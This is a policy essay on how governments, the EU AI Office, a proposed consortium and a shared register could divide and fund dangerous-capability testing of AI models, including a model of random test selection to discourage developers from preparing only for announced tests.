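Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted an international consortium of developers and third-party evaluators to rank risks, delegate tests to suitable evaluators and accredit the evaluators it trusted.

The ranking could prevent a lot of wasted effort. Assume, as in the earlier example, that each test has a 30% chance of missing a real danger and that the tests' errors are independent. A third virology test would lower the chance of missing a real danger from 9% to 2.7%, while the first test of a neglected danger would lower it from 100% to 30%. If the two tests cost the same and the dangers are equally likely to be real, the virology danger would have to be about 11 times as harmful to justify testing it a third time instead of testing the neglected one.

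Developers would have a say in estimating how harmful each danger is. A company whose model is unusually good at persuading people has a reason to argue that tests of political manipulation can wait. The consortium could reduce the risk of capture by giving developers no vote on the ranking, while still having them provide access and report what they have already tested. Delegation would also help, because it would keep developers from choosing a lenient evaluator.

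Accreditation could keep out incompetent evaluators, but it could also protect established ones from competition. If a few established evaluators decide who qualifies, they may sincerely believe that a newcomer's methods are poor and also benefit from excluding it. Newcomers would need a way to appeal to a body that the established evaluators don't control.

A single ranking also makes mistakes more serious. If the consortium overlooked 10% of real dangers and evaluators tested only what it assigned, those 10% would go untested. Five evaluators that each independently overlooked 30% would all miss the same danger only 0.24% of the time. Real evaluators would do so much more often, because they read the same papers and hire each other's former staff. Still, the consortium should reserve perhaps a fifth of its budget for evaluators to spend on dangers they choose themselves.

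National rivalry may be the biggest obstacle. A consortium can't assign a test based on classified material it isn't allowed to see, and in September the White House was unwilling to let even a close ally test American models first. A consortium could more easily start with models that anyone can download, because no company or government has to grant access. It could also start with the evaluation software and general lessons that institutes can share safely.

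### The European AI Office

The European AI Office already has many of the powers a consortium would lack, including the power to appoint testers and to have a dangerous model taken off the European market. Developers that have signed the code of practice also report their results to the Office, so it should know more than most bodies about who has tested what.

Paskov and colleagues propose adding a taskforce on evaluation standards within the bodies the AI Act created. It would develop standards for whether a test measures what it is meant to, whether another team can reproduce the result, and whether the test runs on other organisations' computers. Common standards would make it much more practical to assign work, because the AI Office could move a test from an overloaded evaluator to another and still compare the scores.

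The taskforce would improve the quality of tests but would not divide them up. The Office could use its powers to go further, for example by appointing one group of experts to run the same biology test on every developer's model. But its authority to remove a model covers only the European market. A developer could release a model elsewhere first, and an epidemic caused by its use there could spread to Europe.

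| Candidate | Knows who tests what | Can get access before release | Has money to direct | Has a channel for results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Partly, through agreements with five developers | Yes, if developers agree | Very little | The White House, but no published reports |
| UK AISI | Partly, through its own tests and grants | Yes, if developers agree, though Washington has interfered | More than CAISSI | British ministers and some publications |
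| European AI Office | Yes, for developers that report to it | Has legal powers over models for the European market | Some contracts with outside experts | Its own enforcement staff |
| Proposed consortium | Yes, if members report honestly | Only if developers or governments agree | Whatever its funders provide | Its members |

### Drawing tests at random

An agency that can test only a few dangers may still get developers to prepare for many. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, studies an evaluator that doesn't know every task that matters and a developer that may know of more. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. If it draws tasks at random from a private collection, the developer does best by preparing for everything it thinks might be in the collection. This could include tasks the evaluator has never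 thought of, because the developer doesn't know what the evaluator has overlooked.

The approach has a cost in accuracy. A score based on one random task depends heavily on luck. Drawing k tasks reduces the random error by a factor of roughly the square root of k, so ten tasks give about a third of the error of one. But if the developer learns which tasks came up, it gradually discovers what the evaluator likes to test. Truong and colleagues show that, after t rounds, the loss to society from this narrowing is at most

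4B × kt / (kt + N)

Here N is the number of possible tasks and B is the largest difference in score between any two models on any task. The result assumes that the developer knows all the tasks and starts with an accurate idea of how much each one matters. With 100 possible tasks, the fraction kt / (kt + N) after ten rounds is 9% if one task is drawn per round and 50% if ten are. These are upper limits, so the real loss could be much smaller, but they show why an evaluator can't draw from the same collection forever. Truong and colleagues find that the evaluator has to keep looking for gaps and adding new tasks.

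Their scoring assumes that a higher score is better for society, so it would need to change for dangerous capabilities such as designing pathogens. A government could instead score how well a model's safeguards hold up, or how closely the developer's own safety report predicts what government testers find. The developer would then have a reason to investigate every danger its report might have to cover.

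For random tests to work, the penalty for failing must also be large enough. Suppose there are ten dangers, an agency can test for two, and A must spend $1 million to prepare safeguards against each one. A will fail any test it hasn't prepared for, and each failure delays its release at a cost of $10 million. If the agency announces the two tests, A prepares for those two. If it draws them at random, each danger has a 20% chance of coming up, so skipping one costs A $2 million on average, and A prepares for all ten.

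But if a failure costs only $4 million, A prepares for nothing, because skipping a danger costs an average of $800,000, which is less than the $1 million needed to prepare for it. A would have prepared for two dangers if the agency had announced the tests. A weak agency could therefore make matters worse by not announcing its tests.

Random assignment would work best for tests that an agency can keep ready and run quickly. Laboratory trials take too long to arrange after a draw. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology may already have a suitable platform for the quick tests. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute unveiled a platform that grades models in selected areas with exclusive data. The institute could in principle use such a platform to draw different questions for each model while keeping the full set secret.

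### A shared register and money for the gaps

A lighter alternative is a register in which developers, institutes and third-party evaluators list the tests they plan to run. An entry might name the danger, the kind of test and the quarter when the organisation expects to finish. It would leave out the questions and results, and perhaps exact dates, since competitors could use those to infer when a new model was due.

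In the volunteer's dilemma, five developers that couldn't communicate left about 13 of 100 dangers untested. With a register, developer B could see that developer A had claimed virology and choose a different danger. If nobody had claimed a danger by a set date, a common fund could pay an evaluator to test for it. At $2 million per test, testing for 13 unclaimed dangers would cost $26 million.

Unfortunately, if developers knew that the fund would pay for every unclaimed test, each would do best to claim none. The fund could then have to pay $200 million to cover all 100 dangers, and outside donors would be paying for tests that developers used to run themselves.

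A levy would solve much of this problem. If the five developers split the $2 million cost of each unclaimed test, each would pay $400,000 for a benefit worth $10 million. Their combined gain would be $48 million per danger, the same as if an agency had ordered one of them to do the work. They might still claim very few tests, but this would no longer matter much, because the levy could pay for whoever was best at each one.

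This design still relies on central judgement, because the fund's manager would decide which dangers were worth $2 million and which evaluator won the contract. But a mistaken or biased decision would do less damage than under full central assignment, because anyone could add a danger to the register and any other funder could pay for it. If one government stopped contributing, the other entries would remain. A government that couldn't discuss its classified tests could still list "attacks on power grids" and leave out the details.

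Central assignment works better than a register when the tests need to differ, because a register that lists only subjects can't show whether two biology tests use the same threat model. An agency with access to both methods could ask the second team to try something else. It could also reassign people quickly if a new danger appeared, while under a register the work wouldn't start until somebody volunteered or the fund held a competition.

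Organisations could also abuse the register. One might claim the job of testing for a danger just to look responsible, or to keep a more demanding evaluator from doing it. Claims should therefore expire unless the organisation shows the registrar some progress, perhaps every three months. Two organisations should also be free to claim the same danger if they say how their tests will differ.

A register could list evaluators' requests for access to developers' systems and the developers' answers, though it couldn't force developers to grant access. This would show whether a test was missing because nobody wanted to run it or because a developer had refused. A funder could fix the first problem with a grant, but only a regulator with a right of access could fix the second. UK AISI or the international network of government institutes could host a voluntary register without waiting for new legislation,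 and stronger powers could be added later if developers kept refusing access.
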